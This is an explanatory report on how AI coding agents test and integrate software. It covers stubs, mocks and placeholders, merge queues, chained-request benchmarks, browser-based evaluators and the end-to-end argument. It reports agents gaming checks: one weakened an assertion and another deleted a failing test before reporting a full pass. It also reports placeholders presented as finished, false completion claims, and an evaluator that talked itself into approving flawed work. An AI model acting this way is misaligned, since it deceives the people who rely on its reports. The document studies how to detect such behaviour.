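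Scores are not always this low on work with many parts. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), agents had to complete a full simulated workday, including a project with subtasks that only colleagues could do. Claude Fable 5.2 met every requirement without taking any prohibited action on 69.6% of the 56 workdays, but 13 of the 18 models tested did so on fewer than 20%.

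## Stubs, mocks and placeholders that hide a missing dependency

Agents often test a part with stand-ins because its real dependencies are unavailable or impractical to use. A pass then shows only that the part works with the stand-ins, and the real dependencies may behave differently.

### Why separate tests need stand-ins

Some code can't run without stand-ins. Bach, Razafindranto and colleagues (2026), in *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests*, had language models write tests for openSIL, AMD's open-source library that prepares a processor when a computer starts. Its functions call other modules and hardware. If a test leaves out something a function calls, the build fails before any test can run.

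Their system therefore supplied stand-ins. Some only let the program build, while others returned values chosen to send the function down a particular path. On 48 functions, the best configuration's tests ran an average of 98.8% of the lines. Stand-ins make such a score easier to reach because they can return any value, including one the real hardware never produces. Bach and colleagues point out that the score also doesn't prove that the lines did the right thing.

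Stand-ins can also produce failures on demand. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which payment code may contact a bank up to three times, but should try again only if the bank doesn't answer in time. A tester can't make a real bank time out, so the test uses a mock that times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. Correct code then stops, but a faulty version makes a third call. Both versions report a successful payment, so only a check for exactly two calls exposes the fault, while a check for at least one call would accept both.

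### How a test can confirm a mistake

In the online shop, part C emails the invoice through a mail service. Suppose C's instructions name the service but don't list the fields a message needs:

1. The agent assumes that the customer's address goes in a field called "recipient".
2. It writes C to send messages with that field.
3. It writes a stub that accepts any message with a "recipient" field and replies "sent".
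4. The test sends an invoice to the stub, gets the reply "sent" and passes.
5. The real service calls the field "to" and rejects messages with fields it doesn't recognise, so no customer receives an invoice.

This test could not have exposed the mistake, because the agent built the same assumption into both C and the stub. A stub written from the mail service's documentation would have used "to", and the test would have failed.

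In terms of contracts, a stand-in is an assumption about a part's environment, written as code. The complete argument for C would be:

C works with the stub, and the real service answers C's messages as the stub does ⇒ C works with the real service.

The local test supports only the first half. The second half requires the stub to give the same answers as the service to any message C might send, but the stub doesn't have to copy the whole service.

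Because the stub always replies "sent", the test also never runs C's code for a rejected message, and C might record the invoice as sent anyway. Tests written by language models often check error handling poorly. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, collected 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, had written for 895 complex Java functions, then altered parts of the functions to see whether the tests would fail. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.10 for the blocks that handle errors. The functions were self-contained, so stand-ins don't explain the low score, but a stub that never returns an error would make the problem worse.

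Ning and colleagues tested how well agents write stand-ins for code they can't see. They took 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects, removed the mocks, the stubs' responses and the checks on calls, and asked models to restore them. They also deleted the real dependencies from the agents' workspaces. Three agents, all using DeepSeek-v4-pro, had five minutes for each set.

When the agents finished in time, over 99% of their Java tests and all of their Python tests passed. But only 71% of their stub settings in Java and 54% in Python matched the developers'. In Python, the agents chose the right method to replace about 76% of the time, so much of the disagreement was about what the method should return. Ning and colleagues found that giving agents more time produced more passing tests but not more faithful stand-ins. This makes sense because an agent can run the tests and adjust a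 stub until they pass, but it can't compare the stub with a dependency it doesn't have.

Not all of the mismatches are errors. The comparison required an exact match, so a stub that returned a different but equally suitable value counted as wrong. It also compared the agents' stand-ins with other stand-ins, not with the real dependencies.

### Stand-ins in the tests and in the product

The mail stub, which exists only in the tests, was wrong from the start, but a correct stub can also become outdated when the real service changes. If the service had originally accepted "recipient" and later renamed the field, C would have stopped working while its test continued to pass.

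Agents may be bad at noticing drift. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a benchmark by Shang and colleagues, three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed even though they no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents looked for failures to fix, and drift doesn't cause any in the local tests.

A placeholder stands in for real code in the product itself. For example, the agent might deliver a version of C whose send_invoice function returns "sent" without contacting a mail service. A test that checks only the return value would pass. This is harder to notice than the missing step in the SAM pipeline, because a function with the right name exists and returns a plausible value.

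A stand-in can also replace the behaviour that the test should check. Suppose the test for part B replaces B's tax function with a mock that returns 2399, and checks that the total is 2399. The test would still pass if the real tax function added 2% instead of 20%, or if someone deleted the function's contents.

These cases call for different repairs. If a stub has drifted, someone has to update both the stub and the code that relied on it. If a placeholder remains, part of the product still has to be written. If a mock has replaced the tax function, the function may be correct, but nobody has tested it.

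### Unfinished work or specification gaming?

Placeholders are a normal part of programming. A developer might write an empty send_invoice function so that work on the rest of the shop's software can continue, and fill it in later. An agent that runs out of time can also leave a placeholder honestly, as long as it says that the function is unfinished. But it is specification gaming if the agent uses the placeholder to pass the test instead of doing the work, and then presents the feature as complete.

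The same applies to a mock that replaces the behaviour under test. An agent may replace the tax function because it misunderstood which function the test was for, or because the real function kept failing and a mock made the failure disappear. The finished test could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer needs other evidence:

| Evidence | Suggests an honest leftover or mistake | Suggests gaming |
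|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Lists the placeholder as unfinished | Describes the feature as complete |
| When the stand-in appeared | Before the agent had written the real code | After the real code had failed the test several times |
| What it returns | An error or an obvious dummy value | Exactly the values in the tests |
| The real dependency | Unavailable to the agent | Available, and the agent had already used it |

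No single row is enough to answer the question. An agent can forget a placeholder it created hours earlier and sincerely report that the work is complete. Careless checking could also explain many of Claude Opus 5.5's false reports of completion in the simulated company. The order of events is probably more informative, so it helps to keep a record of the agent's commands and edits as well as the final code.

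### How often agents use mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, drawn from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had configuration files for coding agents. Hora and Robbes identified agents' commits from the listed authors and co-authors, and searched test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Of 100 flagged commits they checked, 94 added stand-ins.

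Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added a stand-in, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this difference comes from which projects use agents. Hora and Robbes also compared the two groups within the same projects, where the typical (median) rates were:

| Projects | Agents | Others | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | Negligible |
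| 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% | Small |

Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in how often new tests created mocks with or without an agent's involvement. They studied 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026, and compared new tests of similar length within the same project. The odds that a test created a mock were 15% lower when an agent had taken part, but the uncertainty ranged from 39% lower to 19% higher. They warn that this range may be too narrow.

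Both results could be right, because one study counted commits and the other counted individual tests. Suppose one test in 20 uses a mock, whoever writes it. A commit with six tests then has a 26% chance of including at least one mock, and a commit with nine tests has a 37% chance. Hora and Robbes didn't adjust for commit size. Milanese and colleagues found that agents' pull requests added tests more often and were larger when they changed tests. The two studies also differed in the programming languages they covered.

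Hora and Robbes suggest that agents use a narrower range of stand-ins. Of the projects where agents had added stand-ins, 32% had at least one commit in which an agent added something called a "fake", compared with 57% for other contributors. But the other contributors made about ten times as many commits with stand-ins across the dataset, so they had more chances to use each kind.

Neither study shows whether agents use too many mocks, because neither examined whether the mocks were accurate or whether using the real dependency would have been practical. A mock may be the best available way to test how code handles a timeout from a bank, but it probably isn't the best way to test code that calls a simple tax function.

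### Placeholders, empty tests and weakened tests

*Decalage* (2026) examined C++ code from four small language models and found that 27.8% of the functions were stubs. Most of the stubs were empty. Others had a comment such as "in a real implementation" instead of code, and these made up roughly 5% to 10% of one model's functions. At best, 22% of a model's assembled files compiled, so a build would have exposed most of the failures. These figures are weak evidence about current coding agents, which use much larger models and can run their code.

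A test can also be empty, meaning that it has no assertion (a statement that compares a result with what it should be) and fails only if the code crashes. In the Java projects, 6.4% of the tests that agents helped to add had no assertion, compared with 10.6% of other tests. Some of the difference could be because Milanese and colleagues counted only assertions written directly in a test, and people were more likely to call helper functions that may contain the assertions. Still, the figures provide no evidence that agents write more empty tests than people do.

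Even tests that contain assertions can miss many faults. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) had three models from 2024 write tests for six Java projects. With a plain prompt, the tests ran 50% of the lines but detected only 34% of the faults the researchers had inserted.

Agents sometimes weaken an existing test to make it pass. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, analysed 300 reports from a system that wrote and repaired tests for a company's web application. One test required a value to equal 5. On its fourth repair attempt, the agent changed the test to accept almost any value other than zero. In another set, the agent couldn't repair one test after several attempts, so it deleted the test and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed.

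Lee gives these as examples and doesn't report how often they occurred. The system's job was to change tests, and its only measure of success was whether they passed. Lee argues that the agent had no reliable way to determine what each test was meant to check, and recommends that a person approve any changed assertion or deleted test. The result fits the definition of specification gaming even if the agent didn't detect that it had made the test useless.

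Results from ordinary programming work are more reassuring. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of programming. The agents edited test files in 445 of those steps, which was expected because the work called for new tests. No agent told the test software to skip a test, and no agent's version passed its own tests while failing the project's original ones. Comparing the two sets of results is a useful safeguard, since an agent can't make the original tests easier by editing its own copy.

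Milanese and colleagues looked for modified tests that had lost all their assertions. This happened to 0.79% of the tests that agents helped to modify and 0.49% of the others, and a few projects accounted for most of the cases. They conclude that the data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people. The study couldn't detect subtler changes, like replacing "equals 5" with "isn't zero". It covered only accepted pull requests, so reviewers may have rejected the worst examples.

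### Comparing the stand-in with the real service

The most direct way to find a wrong stand-in is to run the same tests against it and the real service. For the mail service, the tests might include:

- A message with the address in "to" gets the reply "sent".
- A message with an unknown field gets an error.
- A message with no address gets an error.
- A request with the wrong password gets an error.

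The original stub requires "recipient", so it would fail the first test. If the agent had written the same mistake into the tests, the stub would pass and the real service would fail. Either way, the stub and the real service would give different results, and someone would have to find out why. Once the results match, developers can use the fast stub for everyday work and run the tests on the real service every night to detect drift.

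The method works only for the messages someone thought to test. If nobody tries an invoice with a large attachment, the stub may accept one that the real service would reject. Running the tests against the real service can also cost money or send real emails. Many companies offer a practice version of their service to avoid this, but it too can differ from the live version.

Another option is to record the real service's answers and replay them in later tests, so the answers come from the service rather than from the agent's assumptions. This requires running the real service at least once. Ning and colleagues conclude that recording is impossible in most realistic cases, citing a study by Spadini and colleagues in which 83% of tests with mocks existed because the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a service that is too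 slow or unreliable for everyday tests may still work well enough to record once.

Recordings also go out of date when the service changes, and they cover only the requests that were recorded. If C starts adding an attachment, the old recording can't show how the service would respond.

### Listing stand-ins before delivery

A coordinator can require each agent to list its remaining stand-ins when it hands over its work. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete requests, similarly instructs agents to check their work against the requirements before delivery and "honestly identify anything unfinished". An agent may forget or hide a stand-in, so the coordinator should also search the code. Searching for the words that Hora and Robbes used would be a good start, but it would miss a send_invoice function that only returns "sent" and has no telltale name or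 comment.

A rule that blocks delivery while any stand-in remains makes sense for the product but not for the tests. Without stand-ins, the shop's developers would struggle to test what happens when the bank times out. A strict rule for the product could also encourage agents to disguise placeholders, so it needs an end-to-end check as well.

Some projects restrict stand-ins in tests. The instructions for agents in browser-use, a tool that lets AI systems operate a web browser, prohibit mocking anything except a language model. Hora and Robbes found five commits in which agents had added mocks to the project. Two of these appeared to fall outside the exception, though they may predate the rule.

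### Gaps that the checker reports

In Lean, the proof language used in the Vero benchmark, a programmer who can't yet prove a statement can write "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts the statement for now, so other proofs can use it, but it issues a warning that makes the placeholder much harder to forget.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the shop never charges less than the listed price. The proof relies on a smaller statement, that the tax is never negative, which still has "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean can list every unproved assumption behind the main result, and the list will include the "sorry" even if many steps separate it from that result. The coordinator doesn't have to rely on the agent's report or search for suspicious names.

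The warning doesn't stop the build, so the coordinator has to refuse delivery when it appears. An agent could also avoid the word "sorry" by declaring the statement an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The list of assumptions includes axioms too, so the coordinator should reject any axioms beyond the standard ones. As with Dafny's contracts, the main statement can be too weak even when its proof is complete.

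Bosque, a programming language described in *A-JIT* (2026), applies a similar idea to ordinary code. A programmer or an agent can mark missing code as a "hole" and specify what the code should do. Tools can then find the hole, and an agent can fill it later, even while the program is running.

But in an ordinary programming language, nothing forces an agent to use a hole. A function that only returns "sent" is valid code and will compile. In Lean, an agent that has no proof must either mark the gap or add an assumption that appears in the list, because the checker rejects anything else.

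## Testing the combination as it grows

The real parts eventually have to run together. A team can combine them all after every subtask is finished, or add them one at a time and test the combination after each addition.

### Joining parts one at a time

Suppose two parts of a ten-part program use different units for the same quantity. If the team joins all ten parts at the end and the tests fail, the fault could be in any of 45 pairs. If the team adds the parts one at a time and the tests first fail after the seventh, the fault is probably between the seventh part and one of the six already in place. It could also be between two of the earlier parts, if the seventh is the first to use them together.

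Combining the parts early also stops faults from accumulating. In Traub's web application, a wrong address hid a second fault, a missing field. Hidden faults like this are easier to find while the program is small. A team that combines its parts late may also run out of time, as the main agent did when it rebuilt seqtk.

Testing the combination as it grows takes more test runs (ten in this example instead of one) and some planning, because a part can join only after the parts it relies on, unless stand-ins replace the missing ones. In the online shop, the team would join A and B first. A test with an order of 19.99 euros would then show a total of 2,398.80 euros before anyone had written C.

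When several agents work at once, each finished change goes through four steps:

1. A coordinator merges the change into a trial copy of the main code.
2. It runs the combined tests, which include the change's own tests and the tests of everything accepted so far.
3. If the tests pass, the trial copy becomes the new main code. If they fail, the main code stays as it was, and the change goes back to its author with the names of the failing tests.
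4. The other agents bring the new main code into their own copies before they continue.

The last step keeps agents from building on an outdated version. With this procedure the main code always passes its tests, but untested behaviour can still be wrong, as when the bulk price update left an old price in the cache.

### A manager and several engineers

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tests a system that works roughly this way. A manager divides the work among up to four "engineer" agents, whereas the agents in CooperBench are equal partners.

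The manager first draws up a graph of which units of work depend on which others. It assigns a unit only when everything that unit depends on is already in the main code. It gives files that depend on each other in a circle to the same engineer. Each assignment is a structured message that lists the files, functions and dependencies involved.

Each engineer works in a separate copy of the code, runs the tests that use the files it has changed, and must fix any failures before submitting. The manager then merges the change. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer pulls in the latest main code, resolves the conflict and submits again. After a successful merge, the manager updates the graph and hands out the next task.

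In this description, the tests run in the engineer's copy before the merge. If the main code has changed in the meantime, two incompatible changes could still merge cleanly, and the fault would remain until a later test run exposed it.

Geng and Neubig compared the system with a single agent on two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write the code to reproduce a research paper, and in Commit0-Lite they write Python libraries.

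| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Manager and engineers | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
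| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

The paper's headline gains, 25.6 and 14.7 points, are the largest on each benchmark, and both come from MiniMax 2.5. The other two models gained between 3.6 and 7.4 points. Although the team worked in parallel, it took longer than the single agent in every case.

The team also had a larger budget. On Commit0-Lite, the single agent could take 100 steps, while the manager could take 50 and each of the four engineers 80. Extra steps alone probably don't explain the gains, because doubling the single agent's limit to 200 made little difference and sometimes lowered its score. But the team also differed from the single agent in its planning, separate copies and merging, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

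### Merge queues and batches

Testing one change at a time can become too slow. If the combined tests take 30 minutes, a coordinator can accept at most 48 changes a day. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software company Honeycomb, reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. At Anthropic, merges per day grew more than tenfold, and source control became the biggest bottleneck in development.

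A merge queue saves time by testing several combinations at once. Suppose changes X, Y and Z are waiting to join the main code, M. The queue starts three test runs together:

- M with X
- M with X and Y
- M with X, Y and Z

If all three pass, the changes enter the main code after 30 minutes instead of 90. If only the first passes, X enters and Y goes back to its author. The queue then retests Z on M with X, because Z's earlier run included Y.

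Each run tests the exact version that will become the main code if the changes ahead of it pass. Many teams instead test each change only on the version it started from, which would miss a conflict like the renamed Django function.

The drawback is that all work has to pass through the queue. In mabl's *Reliable builds are the actual unlock* (2026), an engineer at the software-testing company describes how simultaneous builds hit its cloud provider's limits and stopped the queue. The company has lost a day at a time to such breakdowns.

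Testing changes in batches takes fewer runs than testing them one by one. The coordinator combines, say, 16 changes and tests them together. If they pass, it accepts all 16 after a single run. If they fail, it can use bisection to find the change that made the tests start failing, halving the range of possible changes with each run. It tests the first eight changes, then the first four if those eight failed or the first twelve if they passed. After four such runs, it has identified the change, for a total of five runs instead of 16.

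Batches work well only when nearly all changes are sound. If each change has an independent 1% chance of failing, a batch of 16 passes 85% of the time. At 10%, it passes only 19% of the time. A failing batch then often contains several faulty changes, so the search has to start again after each one is found.

Tests can also fail at random. mabl mentions builds that failed intermittently because of a faulty database emulator and unreliable downloads. If this happens during a bisection, the search continues in the wrong half and ends at a harmless change. Repeating a failed run before rejecting anyone's work reduces the risk.

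### When two changes fail only together

Bisection also assumes that a single change is at fault. Suppose the third change in the batch renames phone2numeric, and the eleventh adds code that calls the old name. Each passes alone, but they fail together. The first eight changes pass, the first twelve fail, the first ten pass and the first eleven fail, so the search ends at change 11 without identifying change 3.

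Removing change 11 makes the other 15 pass, but its author will find nothing wrong with it when testing it on the old main code. If changes 3 and 11 had been in the opposite order, the search would have ended at change 3, the rename. Either author could fix the problem, but they need to know that the two changes fail together.

A technique called delta debugging can find such a pair. It keeps some of the changes in place while it searches among the rest:

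1. Test changes 1 to 8 without the others, then 9 to 16 without the others. Both groups pass, so the failure needs something from each.
2. Keep 9 to 16 in place and search the first group. Adding 1 to 4 makes the tests fail, adding only 1 and 2 doesn't, and adding only 3 does. Change 3 is therefore involved.
3. Keep change 3 in place and search the second group in the same way. The tests fail with 9 to 12, pass with 9 and 10, and fail with 11 alone.

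The search takes nine runs, including the first run on the whole batch, while testing every pair could take 120. The search requires that the changes can be combined freely. If change 11 builds on change 9, some combinations won't run, so the coordinator has to keep those two together.

### A trusted compiler as a reference

Carlini used delta debugging on the compiler that 16 agents wrote, after the agents had stalled on a different problem. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

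Compiling most of the kernel with GCC, the established compiler, solved this. Each test run gave the new compiler a different random selection of files, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. The method depends on a shared interface, because the files from both compilers have to link into one program.

A random selection of files is much less likely to expose a fault that involves two files than a fault in one. If the new compiler handles a random tenth of the files, its selection includes a particular file 10% of the time but a particular pair only about 1% of the time. This may be why some pairs still failed together after every file worked separately.

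Carlini also made frequent testing faster by adding an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when its own change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together the agents covered more of the tests.

Most new programs have no equivalent of GCC. If the shop had no trusted version of its tax function, for example, there would have been nothing to swap in. The method works best for rewrites, where the old program can supply every part that isn't ready.

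A reference implementation can also become part of the product. The new compiler still calls GCC for the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on some processors, because the agents couldn't make their own version small enough. Carlini discloses this, but a test that checked only whether Linux starts would not reveal it. He tried to remove this and other limitations but only partly succeeded.

### Building on earlier requests

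Agents can also write the parts one after another, each building on code that an earlier agent left. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models this way in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, derived from the histories of 140 Python projects. Language models wrote the requests from tests that the projects' developers had added, and the agents never saw those tests.

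Each request began a new conversation, so the agent had the code from earlier requests but no memory of writing it. The agent decided when it had finished, and the next request followed whether or not the code had passed the hidden tests. Nobody told the agent the result.

Cuadron and Gupta report that the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. These percentages count different things, and two others in the paper help to explain them:

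| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 95% | Single requests. It is close to the success rate on requests that agents attempted from the developers' own code, which was 93% to 97% depending on the model |
| 66% to 84%, depending on the model | Requests in a chain that left no required test failing, including tests that earlier requests had left failing |
| 51% | Chains whose final code passed every hidden test, even if an agent had broken something and later repaired it |
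| Just under 40% | Chains in which every request passed at its own step and nothing ever broke |

If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, 36% of chains (0.95²⁰) would finish without a failure. This figure should be compared with the share of chains in which nothing ever failed. The 51% also includes chains that agents repaired along the way, so it can exceed 36% even if the agents did no better than expected.

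Cuadron and Gupta made that comparison using each model's own rate of first failures. For Claude Opus 5.5, the formula predicted that 56.8% of chains would have no failure, and 55.7% had none. For Claude Opus 4.8, it predicted 28.7%, and the actual figure was 27.5%. The largest error for any model was 2.9 percentage points.

A small, steady risk therefore explains nearly all of the drop from 95% to just under 40%. Building on broken code can't have caused the drop, because the calculation covers only first failures, which happen while all the earlier work still passes.

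### What broken code does to the next request

A separate experiment provides evidence that broken code makes later work harder. After an agent had unknowingly failed a request, three models attempted the next one, starting both from that faulty code and from the developers' correct code. Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8% of the time on the faulty code and 13.1% on the correct code, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 25.0% and 5.6% for Kimi K3.

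Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code, with success on the next request about 1 point lower on average. But this result leaves out some of the hardest work because it covers only the stages of a project that a model could reach with every earlier request correct. Depending on the model, 9 to 22 of the 140 projects had no such stage.

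In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new code passed all the tests for its own request but broke something that had worked before, which resembles an integration gap. When a first failure broke earlier behaviour, that behaviour had usually been added by a request in the same chain, typically about three requests earlier.

One example comes from cleo, a library for writing command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer can attach to a function. Any one of them was enough to turn the function into a command. Request 9 was to make the decorators work together on the same function. GPT-5.6 had written the first version, but in the new conversation it saw only that the decorators were recent and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It changed two of them so that they only stored information for the third.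 The new test passed, but a function with just one of those two decorators no longer became a command. Five other models satisfied both requests on their first attempt.

Running the tests from request 8 would have caught this failure immediately. BOBA-Bench never adds its hidden tests to the project, so the agents lacked the growing set of combined tests that the four-step procedure relies on. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let agents see the tests from earlier requests, and success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable results.

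Testing changes separately also gives too favourable a picture on two other benchmarks. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it overstates agents' success by up to 20 percentage points. The paper's dataset, SWE-STEPS, has 168 tasks, each a series of 3 to 11 changes to one of six Python projects. In the isolated version, every change starts from clean code written by people. Some of that difference may come from how the agents received the requests, since one version of the test gave them all the requirements at once.

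*ChainSWE* (2026) tests agents on repairing several bugs in a row. Agents failed 663 times on the second or third bug. In 318 of these cases (48%), they could repair the same bug when people had repaired the earlier ones. This share rose from 43% for the second bug to 52% for the third. Luck could account for some of the 318 cases, since agents don't always get the same result twice. The agents' earlier repairs can't explain the other 345 failures.

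### Whether agents can do the checking

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this helped very little. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the new request's hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those where the agent's last tests had passed. Agents mostly tested what they had written, which didn't always match the request.

Asking another agent to review the work didn't help much either. Cuadron and Gupta gave each model 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the models judged 53% correctly. A reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 50%. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but no better at telling wrong implementations from correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the correct ones.

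These cases were difficult because the original agent had already submitted all of them as complete. A reviewer might do better on a random sample with more obvious mistakes, but a coordinator needs help with the faults that the original agent missed.

A reliable external check helped more. In another run, the agent was notified after each failed request that external verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The notice gave no details of what was wrong, and agents repaired only a tenth to a third of their failures in one round. When the notice listed the failing tests, they repaired a quarter to a half. A coordinator that sends a change back for repair should therefore include the test results.

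With repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 points, so the coordinator needs to rerun all the combined tests after a repair as well. The check was also unrealistically good because it used the hidden tests. Occasional mistakes by the check did little harm. Completion fell by at most 2 points when the researchers rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit.

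### Testing through the user interface

A program can also pass its tests and still not work for its users. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* describes a system in which one agent plans an application, a second builds it and a third, the evaluator, tries it out. The evaluator clicks through the running program in a web browser, as a user would, and also checks the program's database and the interface to its server.

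The engineer who built the system first asked a single agent for a program that lets people make simple video games. The result had working editors for levels and characters. But when the engineer started a game, the characters appeared and didn't respond to any input. The code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen indicated where the fault was.

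The three-agent system produced a game that the engineer could play. Before each stage of the work, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria. This version cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. It also began with a much more detailed plan, so the improvement can't all be credited to the evaluator.

In a later test, the system built a music-production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the recording button was a placeholder, like the send_invoice function that only returned "sent". The button switched on and off but captured no sound.

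Browser testing can miss problems too. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system, agents had trouble with the browser's own alert windows because their testing tool couldn't detect them. The music program's evaluator couldn't hear, so it was little help in judging the music.

The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real problems, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Anthropic's engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable. Even then, it missed bugs in features that took many clicks to reach. The account doesn't give the share of faults it caught, so we can't compare the evaluator with the reviewers in BOBA-Bench.

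With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer ran the evaluator only after the builder had finished, instead of after every stage. The builder could now handle many tasks reliably on its own, and for those the evaluator only added overhead. But this system had a single builder, so there were no parallel changes to merge. A team of agents has more reason to keep testing after each merge, because none of them has seen all of the code.

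## How much end-to-end checking must remain

Testing after every merge finds many faults while a program is being built, but a team also has to decide how much to test the finished program. Checks along the way can't fully replace a check at the end, for reasons that three computer scientists published in 1984 as the end-to-end argument.

### Checking a file at both ends

Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B:

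1. A reads the file from its disk.
2. A's network software splits the file into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. B's network software unpacks the data.
5. B writes the file to its own disk.

Any step of the transfer can go wrong. A disk can return the wrong data, a program can make a mistake while copying, the network can lose a packet, and either computer can crash. Saltzer and colleagues suggest a check at the end instead of safeguards at each step. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the contents change. Computer A compares this with the checksum of the original and starts the transfer again if they differ.

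The file transfer needs this comparison no matter how reliable the network is, because the network can't detect damage on B's disk. Once the comparison is in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

A network at MIT that lacked end-to-end checking corrupted some of an operating system's source files, even though it verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that pass data from one local network to the next. Programmers knew about the checksums and assumed that their files were safe, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million, and the source files were repeatedly sent through it. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

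The local checks on the hops worked as designed but didn't cover everything that could damage a file. The end-to-end argument shows that a final check is necessary in such cases, but not that the local ones are useless. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average if the whole file is resent each time. A file of 1,000 packets would take about 23,000 attempts. Resending only the lost packets avoids nearly all of this work. Saltzer and colleagues therefore decide how much to check along the way by weighing effort against performance.

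The same reasoning applies to subtasks. If each of ten subtasks has an independent 90% chance of being correct, all ten are correct only 35% of the time. Local checks make the final test much more likely to pass.

A checksum is a stronger check than an end-to-end test of a program, though. It covers every transfer and compares the whole result with the original, while a test order for 19.99 euros covers only one of the possible orders. Repeating a failed transfer also often fixes the problem, because many network faults are temporary, whereas a program that confuses cents with euros will make the same mistake each time it runs.

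Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", because it depends on where the ends are. In a live phone call, for example, the ends are two people, and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a lost word, so resending damaged packets isn't worth the delay. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask the speaker to repeat anything, so accuracy matters more than speed.

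Another of the paper's examples is the ARPANET, an early computer network that confirmed the delivery of each message. Programs had little use for these confirmations, because they needed to know whether the other computer had acted on the message. In the online shop, a "sent" reply from the mail service has the same weakness, so an end-to-end check has to look at the invoice in the customer's inbox.

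### Boeing's Starliner

Boeing tested the software for Starliner, its capsule for carrying astronauts, one mission segment at a time. John Mulholland, who managed the programme, said that a single simulation from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours and that the team thought it more logical to test the segments separately (Spaceflight Now, *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*).

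Starliner first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket. The capsule was supposed to set its clock from the rocket during the final countdown, but it took the time nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020). After Starliner separated from the rocket, its clock showed that the time for an important engine firing had passed many hours earlier, so its software skipped the firing. Ground controllers put the capsule into orbit manually, but it no longer had enough fuel to reach the International Space Station and landed two days later.

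Boeing had run joint simulations with the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, but these stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. The firing was due about half an hour after liftoff. Mulholland said that running the joint test for a few more minutes would have exposed the error.

The mistake led engineers to review the rest of the software during the flight, and they found a second fault. Before re-entry, Starliner drops its service module, which then fires its thrusters to move away. The module's controller needs one thruster map before separation and another after. Boeing had included only the first, so the module could have hit the capsule.

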